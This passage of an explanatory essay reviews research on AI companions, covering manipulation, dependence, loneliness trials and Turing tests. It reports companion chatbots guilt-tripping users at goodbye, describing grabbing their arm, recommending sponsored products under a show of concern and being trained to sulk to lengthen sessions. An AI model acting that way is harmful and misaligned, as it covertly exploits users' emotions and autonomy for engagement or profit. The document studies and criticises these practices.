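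Some users may not be pretending. Shevlin cites a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming in which two-thirds of respondents agreed, at least partly, that ChatGPT was conscious. They had just read a short explanation of what it means to have experiences, so they presumably understood the question. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from living by a belief, but the result fits badly with the idea that all users are pretending. People can also discover only afterwards that they had not been pretending. Maeda and Quan-Haase recall lonelygirl15, a video diary from the mid-2000s whose viewers felt betrayed when they learned that the diarist was played by an actress.

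None of this supports step 3 of Sparrow's argument. Someone can say "please" to a computer without believing that it has feelings, so social responses are poor evidence of false beliefs. They do show that knowing the truth may not protect people. Dana can know that Sam is never lonely and still feel bad about logging off. Reminding her that Sam is an AI would not correct a false belief, because she doesn't have one. If the company profits from that feeling, it is more accurate to accuse it of manipulation than of deception.

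### What makes influence manipulative

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish between influencing a decision by changing a person's options and by changing how the person understands them. Persuasion does either one openly, through arguments or through incentives that the person can refuse. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but the victim still understands the situation and can explain afterwards why they gave in. Manipulation is hidden influence that interferes with how someone makes up their mind, so that they act on another person's reasons while believing those reasons are their own.

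They illustrate the difference with martinis. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends parade the finest ones in front of you. They are tempting you, but you can see what they are doing and weigh it as you would any other temptation. Now suppose different friends want you to stay sober. They know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and don't tell you why. These friends have manipulated you, even though the articles may be accurate and you agree that you shouldn't drink.

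An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers can work out roughly why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put them there, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

Susser and colleagues focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, because it is often impossible to establish what went on in someone's mind. These practices are hidden, exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and target particular people, though only hiddenness is strictly necessary. Exploiting a weakness is how the influence works, and targeting makes it more effective and more worrying.

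### A reminder, a goodbye and a recommendation

Suppose Dana has asked Sam to remind her about a job application, and on Thursday she receives the message, "Your application closes tomorrow." The message is targeted, since it depends on what the app has stored about her, but it isn't manipulative. She knows why it came, it serves a purpose she chose, and it makes up for her forgetfulness without exploiting it. The same message could be manipulative if the company had noticed that Dana talks for hours when she is anxious about work, and timed the reminder for bedtime to start one of those conversations.

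Guilt trips are harder to classify. Dana types good night, and Sam answers, "Already? I suppose I'll just sit here by myself, then." Companion apps do send messages like this, and experimenters have tested their effects. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation if Dana recognises it as a guilt trip. They argue that someone who knows they are being guilted is coerced if they can't resist, and has acted on a bad reason if they can resist but don't. Other philosophers disagree. According to the Prindle Institute, Marcia Baron counts open pressure, including guilt trips, as one of three main types of manipulation.

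Even on the stricter account, the goodbye may be manipulative because its purpose is hidden from Dana, as the purpose of the alcohol lobby's picture was hidden from people who saw it. She recognises the guilt, but she may take it for a quirk of Sam's personality, although the company kept the line because it lengthens sessions. But this verdict depends on what Dana has read. If she has learned from a newspaper how the trick works, the influence is no longer hidden, yet she may feel just as guilty. This is a good reason to prefer a broader definition, on which the message is manipulative if it works on her emotions and gives her no real reason to stay.

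In the third case, Dana mentions that she has been sleeping badly. Sam says, "I worry about you. Try this tea," and names a brand whose maker has paid for the mention. This practice is hidden and targeted, and it exploits both her tiredness and her affection for Sam. Shevlin warns that people who ask a supposed friend what to buy may not realise that commercial motives have influenced the answer. It makes no difference if the tea works, just as it made no difference that the articles about calories were true. A clear notice that the maker had paid would let Dana discount the advice, which would largely satisfy Susser and colleagues, but not someone who objects to using "I worry about you" as a sales technique.

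### When nobody meant to manipulate

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation must be intentional, but intent is hard to establish with LLMs. Perhaps nobody at the company wrote Sam's goodbye or asked for anything like it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of data sources commonly used to train models, in which a fifth of the dialogues referred to behaviour that would count as human-like in an AI, such as crying at a film. A model can learn to sulk from human dialogue, and if the company then trains it to keep conversations going, it may sulk more often because sulking keeps users talking.

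Some philosophers would therefore drop the requirement. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at non-accidental influence, whether or not anyone intended it. The sulking is no accident if it happens because the system optimises for longer sessions. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk defends a related "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to people doesn't explain why the influencer chose that method. Sam's goodbye fits this description even if Dana sees through it and no employee planned it. The view may be too broad, though, because people who tell a joke to cheer up a friend don't choose it for the reasons it reveals either.

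The dispute over intention may matter less to regulators than it seems. A company that measures how long people stay will eventually learn that guilt keeps them from leaving, and if it then continues to use guilt-inducing messages, its intention isn't hard to identify. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that excessive influence can undermine a user's autonomy whether or not anyone intended it.

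### From causes through traits to harms

An AI companion might harm people even if no one deceives or manipulates them. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) try to map how this could happen in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They start from the product, whereas the review by Ferrario and colleagues starts from what users attribute to an agent. They list eighteen traits that a companion might have, linking each to its possible causes and harms, and analyse four of them in detail.

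The scheme draws on eight causes:

- the companion's digital nature
- training data that exhibit the trait
- misaligned objectives, such as training a system to maximise engagement
- commercial incentives
- short design cycles
- the lack of settled norms for relationships with AI
- design for believability, so that users suspend their disbelief about the companion's feelings
- design that gives users what they want now over what they want on reflection, like handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit

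There are eleven harms, including reduced well-being, reduced autonomy, worse human relationships, deception, injustice and death. Two others are the loss of resources such as time and money, and a decline in how much people influence one another compared with how much AI influences them. These two matter mainly because of what they lead to.

One of the four main traits is the absence of natural endpoints. Human relationships end when people die, move away, quarrel or lose interest, but a relationship with a companion app can continue indefinitely because the companion is digital, and subscriptions make this profitable. A team that releases a new version every few weeks has little chance to observe what a relationship is like after several years. Users may prefer a companion that never leaves, even if they would also like to avoid the consequences, and there is no accepted norm that designers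 should provide a way to end the relationship.

The first consequence is guilt. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who was shocked to realise that the companion's existence depended on their continuing to talk to it. The user knew it was a program but wanted to be sure that it could "go on without me", and had found it hard to face since. Knox and colleagues link such guilt to reduced autonomy, because the user can't give up a commitment to something that may have no needs. Time spent on it may mean less contact with other people and the physical world, and the subscription costs money. All of this is likely to reduce well-being.

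Knox and colleagues count people as harmed if they are worse off overall than they would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. They admit that the comparison with human relationships is unclear, because bereavement and break-ups are often terrible, so they rely on the comparison with a better-designed companion. Such a companion could gradually become more independent, or its story could end, as it did for some Tamagotchis, 1990s virtual pets that grew up, found a partner and left.

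This standard is demanding because an app that improves someone's life could still count as harming them if a better product would have helped more. Knox and colleagues say that merely failing to benefit someone isn't a harm, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the baseline is a product that nobody has built. The remedy also involves more deception, so Sparrow would probably not consider it an improvement. If Sam announces that he is leaving to travel the world, Dana may feel less guilty, but only because the company has told her another story about a person who doesn't exist.

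Knox and colleagues describe the arrows as speculative hypotheses for others to test. They took the traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and included those they found plausibly harmful. This kind of argument can show that it would be wrong to build a companion that people feel unable to leave, because the company would profit from a burden on their autonomy. A Reddit post shows that at least one person has felt unable to leave one, but the argument can't show how many people do.

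### Harm that builds up

People who test AI systems have mostly checked replies one at a time, looking for abuse, dangerous advice or falsehoods. They would miss an interaction harm, which develops over many exchanges even though each message is harmless by itself. Suppose that every evening for six months a chatbot called Sam tells Dana some version of "That makes sense" and "I'm always here." No reviewer would object to either sentence, but Dana might come to find her sister tiring, because her sister argues and is sometimes busy.

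Maeda and Quan-Haase suggest how this could happen. A chatbot takes turns, paraphrases what the user has said and asks follow-up questions, which creates an illusion of reciprocity. The user then attributes missing qualities to the chatbot, such as a motive or a mood, which Maeda and Quan-Haase call "projective inference". Over time, the chatbot acquires a stable role, perhaps that of therapist, and the user takes the role of patient. The user now trusts the character rather than any particular answer, and so checks the answers less and confides more, which elicits more sympathetic replies. Unlike a celebrity, who can lose the loyalty of fans, a chatbot has nothing at stake and can't take responsibility for anything.

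Akbulut and colleagues also identify trust and emotional attachment as the main ways human-like design can lead to harm. One harm they describe is a false sense of responsibility, in which a user feels compelled to keep checking on the AI at the expense of their own well-being. Shevlin raises the possibility of "social deskilling", in which people get used to conversations where no one challenges them and they never have to consider what the other party wants to talk about.

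If such harms exist, rules about individual messages will miss them, and so will the criteria of Susser and colleagues if we apply them to one message at a time. We would have to judge the whole pattern of messages, which only the provider is in a position to see. A tester would have to follow people for weeks and measure changes in them as well as in the text.

However, every close relationship changes people gradually, and the same six months of messages might have given a shyer person the confidence to call her sister. "It builds up" describes how a harm could occur, but it isn't a reason to think one has occurred unless we can say how Dana would otherwise have spent her evenings.

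### The case for artificial companions

The deception argument does not apply to some of the benefits. Knox and colleagues, who match many of the harms they describe with possible benefits, mention voice agents that have shown promise in helping autistic adolescents manage daily routines and practise conversation. They also describe ElliQ, a tabletop robot meant to help older people live independently and to connect them with relatives by video and text. These people gain autonomy or company without believing that a machine loves them. Even Sparrow allowed that robot pets might bring their owners into contact with other people, as real pets do.

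Inclusion also matters, because disability, stigma or a shortage of therapists can cut people off from help, and a companion that is always available may be the only support within reach. Sparrow thought it perverse to offer robots to isolated old people when society could offer them human contact. This is persuasive as a criticism of social policy, but it gives little guidance about a particular person, because withholding the robot doesn't provide that person with human contact.

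The two sides really disagree about comfort. Shevlin cites a study of people who used chatbots while grieving. One of them had talked to an imitation of their father and found that it helped in a way friends and family could not. Sparrow holds that illusory experiences count for nothing, so he would have to say that this comfort added nothing to the person's life. That claim is much stronger than his argument requires. One can think that being loved is better than seeming to be loved, and that a company shouldn't confuse the two, while accepting that comfort is worth something to a person in pain.

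It can also be criticized as paternalistic. Dana is an adult who knows what Sam is. If she values their conversations, a philosopher who calls them worthless, or a regulator who forbids them, is replacing her idea of a good life with someone else's. Shevlin regards the conflict between autonomy and well-being as a serious problem for designers and expects the answer to depend heavily on context. He has in mind harder cases than Dana's, such as a user who wants encouragement to harm himself.

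Knox and colleagues' cigarette example suggests one way to limit the conflict. Helping people do what they want on reflection is not obviously paternalistic, so an app could let Dana set a limit on her evenings with Sam and then keep to it. But if she has thought it over and wants to go on talking to him every night, the same principle supports leaving her alone.

The charge of paternalism is strongest against banning AI companions for adults, and it has some force against making them colder than their users would like. It has very little force against requiring a company to disclose that a tea merchant has paid for Sam's advice, or to stop Sam from sulking when Dana says good night, because neither rule takes away anything she has chosen.

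## Experiments on companionship, loneliness and dependence

Researchers can estimate a chatbot's average effect on a group by randomly assigning who talks to one, although they can't observe how Dana herself would have spent her evenings without Sam. If people choose for themselves, comparisons between users and non-users are hard to interpret, because loneliness is itself a reason to use a chatbot. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes lonely people turning to AI companions as safe, always available substitutes for human contact, so we would expect many users to be lonely even if the apps had no effect on loneliness or reduced it slightly.

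The correlations also conflict. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up more intense or personal use had lower well-being, which the paper attributes mainly to their spending less time with others in person. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so another event between the surveys, such as a close friend moving away, could explain the heavier use, the reduced contact and the lower well-being.

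### Fifteen minutes of relief

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked online workers to rate their loneliness, spend 15 minutes on an assigned activity and rate it again. Some chatted with "Jessie", an upbeat character that the researchers had built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers told another group that Jessie was human. Average loneliness on a 100-point scale changed as follows:

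| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatting with an AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI presented as human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The YouTube group's change was too small to distinguish from chance. Scores fell by 0.25 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's scores vary, after people chatted with an AI. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about a tenth of its members.

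The AI did about as well as a human stranger, but the groups had only 32 to 58 people each, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The researchers excluded about half of the participants, mostly for failing a question about the survey, though the results held when those people were included. Only 37% of the people in the deception group believed that Jessie was human, and the researchers analysed only those people, so the group was no longer random.

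In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 three different sets of instructions and assigned each of 1,381 people to one version. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant. It didn't fall among people whose chatbot could help only with arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion. People also felt more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 versus 25 out of 100), and the researchers conclude that feeling heard matters more than the chatbot's conversational skill. If so, the warm manner that critics call deceptive also provides the comfort, and a rule that made agents colder would probably reduce the comfort along with the alleged deception.

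Participants could tell that the study was about loneliness, and some may have reported feeling better to please the researchers. The researchers repeated the test with people who rated their loneliness only after the chat, and again found a benefit. This makes it less likely that the benefit came from people just adjusting an earlier rating, but they could still have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

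### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a one-week version, in which 314 people completed a 15-minute chat every day and 362 others only rated their loneliness. Chatting lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. Loneliness also declined over the week among the people who never chatted, so the gradual improvement can't be attributed to the chatbot. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions". On this evidence, Dana would feel better after talking to Sam, but much of the effect would probably be gone by the next evening.

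Two trials looked for a more lasting benefit and found none. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li assigned 296 first-term university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around nine percent. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. A simpler explanation may be that new students are looking for friends, and two who get on by text can meet in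 person.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but a trial this small could miss an effect of the size that De Freitas and colleagues measured. Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had more impact on their relationships. This part of the analysis is correlational because the researchers didn't randomise how human Replika seemed. Their main measure of impact also counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate harm.

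### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, whose product they were testing, ran a larger trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three types of conversation, which made nine conditions:

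- Mode: text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- Conversation: any topic, a personal prompt each day (such as what the person was most grateful for), or a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

They enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 who completed the study and followed its rules. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4, socialising with people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. Problematic use means compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. These are the main regression coefficients at the end of the trial, after adjusting for each person's earlier score:

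| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with any topic | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One SD more daily time with the chatbot | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

All of these effects are small. The last row shows only a correlation, as does the finding that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer socialised less. The researchers didn't assign anyone to talk longer, and people who were having a bad month may have talked more because of it.

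The results in the first three rows are less certain because Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent, which the conditions themselves changed. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. A voice user who talked for six minutes was therefore typical, while a text user who did so was unusually keen, and this mismatch may explain some of the voice's apparent advantage. The advantage also faded among heavier users. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than equally heavy users of text.

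Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. But every group used a chatbot, so the cause could have been the time of year. For the same reason, the trial can help show which version of ChatGPT is better for people, but not whether using it is better than not using it. The researchers also first measured dependence after the first week of use, so they would have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days.

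### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, treated warmth like the dose of a drug. An LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that makes the model more inclined to joke, claim emotions, talk about itself and show interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it while the model was composing its replies:

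h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The model was warmest at λ = +1, cold and formal at −1, and behaved as usual at 0. Simulated users who asked the model to change its manner had little success, even at stronger doses than these, whereas models given only written instructions often changed when asked.

A representative sample of 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

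People rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the month, those who used the warmer models were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended than those who used the colder ones, and at the end they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their sense that the AI understood them declined from week to week. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

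An estimated 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This share was about four percentage points higher with a warm model than with a cold one (one extra person in every 23), and about nine points higher for people who also discussed personal matters (one in 11). Many people therefore fitted the pattern without a warm model. Sadness rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access, so the rise may reflect ordinary regret that something pleasant was ending.

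The warm models lifted people's mood slightly just after a conversation but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. The estimated difference in emotional health between warm and cold models was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a sizeable average benefit or harm over that period is unlikely. Discussing personal matters left people slightly worse off than discussing policy, by 0.06 SD. Comparison with a separate group who had only one session suggests that the policy discussions had helped and the personal ones had no effect, but the researchers didn't assign people randomly between the two studies.

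Attachment peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and the warmest model put some people off. The researchers also rated 100 commercial models on this scale, and the median model from 2025 scored about 0.3. A company may therefore create more attachment with a friendly general assistant than with a character that declares its love. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter.

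### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Relative to the shorter break, the longer one reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD and increased in-person social contact by 0.18 SD. It had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

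About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than companionship, and only 3% of participants' conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. If this explains the result, a chatbot can reduce human contact just by being useful, even if nobody confides in it or becomes attached to it, and a warning label saying "I am an AI" would not prevent this.

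The effect is small and open to doubt. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied with the longer break received $80, compared with less than $6 for the shorter one. About 14% of the longer-break group and 26% of the shorter-break group dropped out before the final survey, although the estimate was similar when Zhao and colleagues corrected for this. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

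### Why trials of therapeutic chatbots don't settle the matter

Therapeutic chatbots have better trial results than companion apps, at least for short-term symptoms. Li and colleagues regard the evidence that companion apps reduce loneliness for long as still emerging. The results for therapeutic chatbots don't carry over to companion apps, because a therapeutic chatbot has a goal, such as a lower depression score, and succeeds if people no longer need it. Dana's conversations with Sam have no programme to complete, and the company earns more the longer she stays. A trial that measured her depression after several weeks of exercises wouldn't show whether she could give him up. Talking about feelings isn't enough to make a chatbot therapeutic either, since a month of personal conversations brought no such benefit in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

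### How researchers measure dependence

The trials measured several different things, only some of which come close to emotional dependence in the sense of compulsive, exclusive or damaging reliance:

| Measure | Used by | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Craving questionnaire | Fang and colleagues | Distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it |
| Problematic-use questionnaire | Fang and colleagues | Compulsive use that harms other parts of life |
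| Separation distress | Kirk and colleagues | Sadness that the week's conversations are over |
| Reliance | Kirk and colleagues | Wanting to discuss problems between sessions, and using the AI's information or advice |
| Goodbye test | Kirk and colleagues | Choosing to spend extra time saying goodbye |
| Continued use | Guingrich and Graziano | Still using the product four weeks after the study |

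These measures can give conflicting results even within a single trial. People who used ChatGPT's engaging voice spent the most time with it but scored lower on dependence than people who used text. In the goodbye test, the 44% of people who chose to say goodbye had reported more separation distress than those who didn't. Yet the warmer models caused more distress on the questionnaire than the colder ones, while people were about as likely to say goodbye to either.

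The trials' results also conflict. Personal conversations lowered dependence slightly in the ChatGPT trial but raised reliance by almost 9 points out of 100 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The trials used different comparison groups and different questions. A higher reliance score needn't be a problem, since someone who acts on a chatbot's good advice about sleep, for example, will score higher.

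Continued use is just as ambiguous. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at the four-week follow-up. In a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, people used it 3.5 days a week although the study required only two, which *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) interprets as a sign of the app's appeal. Researchers testing a companion app might have interpreted the same figure as a sign of dependence.

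Diel and colleagues find similar problems in the questionnaires used outside these trials. Researchers have adapted many of them from scales for addiction to social media or smartphones, and some may not distinguish emotional from practical dependence. Others measure attachment but not signs of dependence. Dana could score high because she plans her week with Sam, or because she is fond of him. Researchers would learn more by asking whether she has tried to cut down and failed, or has stopped seeing people she used to see.

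### Weighing comfort against dependence

The comfort a chatbot gives may lead to dependence. If a chatbot reliably makes a user feel better for an hour, she has a reason to come back the next day, even if she is no less lonely at the end of the month. Several randomised experiments provide fairly good evidence of brief comfort, but the evidence for dependence is weaker. Warm models make people somewhat sadder to stop and more interested in AI companionship, but none of these trials shows that a chatbot made people dependent in the full sense.

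The trials weren't well suited to detecting dependence or rare, serious harm. None that measured attachment or dependence had people use a chatbot for more than four weeks, and most participants were paid adults who talked for 5 to 15 minutes a day to an agent they hadn't chosen. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged 28 minutes a day. The trials included few children or people who spend whole evenings with a character they love. Serious harm to one user in a hundred would barely change the average results, and it would be unethical to assign people at high risk to use a companion to test for such harm.

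Questionnaires about loneliness may also miss slower changes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that someone who sees less of other people may not feel lonely at first but may gradually lose the ability to connect with them.

Most of the trials also used models, such as GPT-3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, that are much less advanced than the ones people talk to now. Newer models may be better at making people feel heard, which could increase both comfort and attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Experiments that introduce people to chatbots are also becoming harder to run as fewer people are new to them. Zhao and colleagues expect researchers will increasingly have to take AI away from people who already use it, but the most attached users are probably the least likely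 to volunteer for such studies.

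## Experiments on human-likeness, persuasion and flattery

The trials of companionship mostly measured how people felt after days or weeks of conversation. Other experimenters have asked whether an agent can change what people believe or do by passing for a person, arguing a case, pressing them to stay in the conversation or telling them they are right. Most of these experiments involve a single conversation, so they provide little evidence about relationships, but they test deception and manipulation more directly.

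### Passing for a person

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a version of the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The often-quoted figure of 73% is the share of games in which judges picked GPT-4.5 over the human. Guessing would have produced 50%, so judges found the model more convincing than the people it was up against.

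This result depended heavily on the instructions. Jones and Bergen told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they gave it only some background facts and told it to convince the judge that it was human, its share fell to 36%. GPT-4o with similarly minimal instructions reached 21%, no better than the 1960s program ELIZA at 23%. Li and colleagues point out that companies use the same techniques in companion apps, where characters have names, backstories and an informal manner.

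Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experience were among the least useful, probably because the models' training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its instructions. Few people would do either to someone they were starting to like. Knowing more about LLMs or using chatbots often didn't reliably help judges.

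The median game had only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, and its successor GPT-5 won 59% of games. Meta's Llama 3.1, the only LLM in both versions, won 56%, compared with 65% in the five-minute games with people from the same recruitment site. That drop could easily be chance, but judges might also do better with more time.

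These results show that people can't count on noticing when a stranger in a chat window is a program. They don't show that a program could keep up the pretence for months with a friend who expected it to remember past conversations or meet in person. They also have little bearing on Dana, who has known from the start that Sam is an AI. The deception that might matter in her case is about whether he cares, which imitation games don't test.

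### Human-like behaviour and human-like impressions

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied systems that had not been told to pose as people. They listed 14 human-like behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as empathy and validation. An LLM playing a user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four general-purpose assistants from 2024, and three other LLMs checked every reply for these behaviours.

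All four assistants had similar profiles, with relationship-building the most frequent category. Human-like behaviour was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so single-message tests will miss much of this behaviour. Human-like behaviour was also more likely in a reply if the previous reply had shown it, although this could partly reflect the subject of the conversation.

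To test whether people noticed human-like behaviour, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,101 adults to use one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to behave in a more human-like way than the other. After 10 to 20 minutes, people rated the more human-like version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25. The published statistics imply that a random user of the more human-like version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

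Participants also described their chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program scored how much the wording treated it as human. The same calculation gives about 52% here, close to the 50% expected by chance. People readily agree that a chatbot seems human-like when asked in a questionnaire, but the cues hardly changed how they wrote about it. Neither measure shows that anyone formed a false belief, since a person can rate Sam 5 out of 5 for human-likeness without believing it is human.

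### Does it help to tell people?

If people trust an agent because they take it for a human, telling them it is an AI should weaken its influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues that covers research up to October 2025, cites some evidence that political arguments can become less persuasive when they carry an AI label. But a label makes people discount an argument because of its source, whether the argument is good or bad, so they may also discount sound advice about a vaccine.

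Chatbots also keep a good deal of influence when they are labelled as AI. In an experiment on hidden incentives described below, the researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI, and the chatbot still affected their beliefs. Many participants in the goodbye experiments were polite to a chatbot they knew was a program. Neither study randomised disclosure, so we can't tell from them how much more influence an undisclosed AI would have had. The loneliness experiment did vary what people were told, but only 37% of those told that the chatbot Jessie was human believed it.

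An experiment on a label attached to a single argument is also a poor guide to a long relationship. Dana read Sam's label months ago. Regulators would need to know whether repeating the label changes what she confides or how far she follows his advice, and a one-off survey can't show that.

### Pressure at the goodbye

Sam's sulky reply to "good night" has many real counterparts. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they could just close the app. Users did so in 12% of conversations on the well-being app Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond.

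The researchers then had GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the answer. After 200 farewells per app, two of the researchers judged which answers were emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative answers |
|---|---:|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
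| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The published average of 37% excludes Flourish; with it, the figure would be 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the manipulative answers described restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had drawn up the categories themselves. On Character.AI and similar apps, the testers picked popular characters, many of which users had written. A possessive answer may come from a character written to be possessive, so the audit shows how often such messages occur but not who intended them.

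To test what the messages do, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then choose one of three ready-made farewells. The companion gave a randomly assigned answer, after which people could leave or go on talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The results, with that rating in the last column, were as follows:

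| Companion's answer | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

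Every manipulative answer kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective answer kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

That answer, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked by making people curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but didn't make people expect to enjoy the conversation more. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The neediest answers tended to make people angry, and some stayed just long enough to object. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of people said again that they were leaving and 43% replied politely; one person whose companion had grabbed their arm offered to talk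 again that evening.

People who read the hint rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were not detectably more likely to want to quit or to warn others. Customers may therefore punish a company whose characters beg or threaten, but they are unlikely to make companies drop the tactic that keeps people chatting longest.

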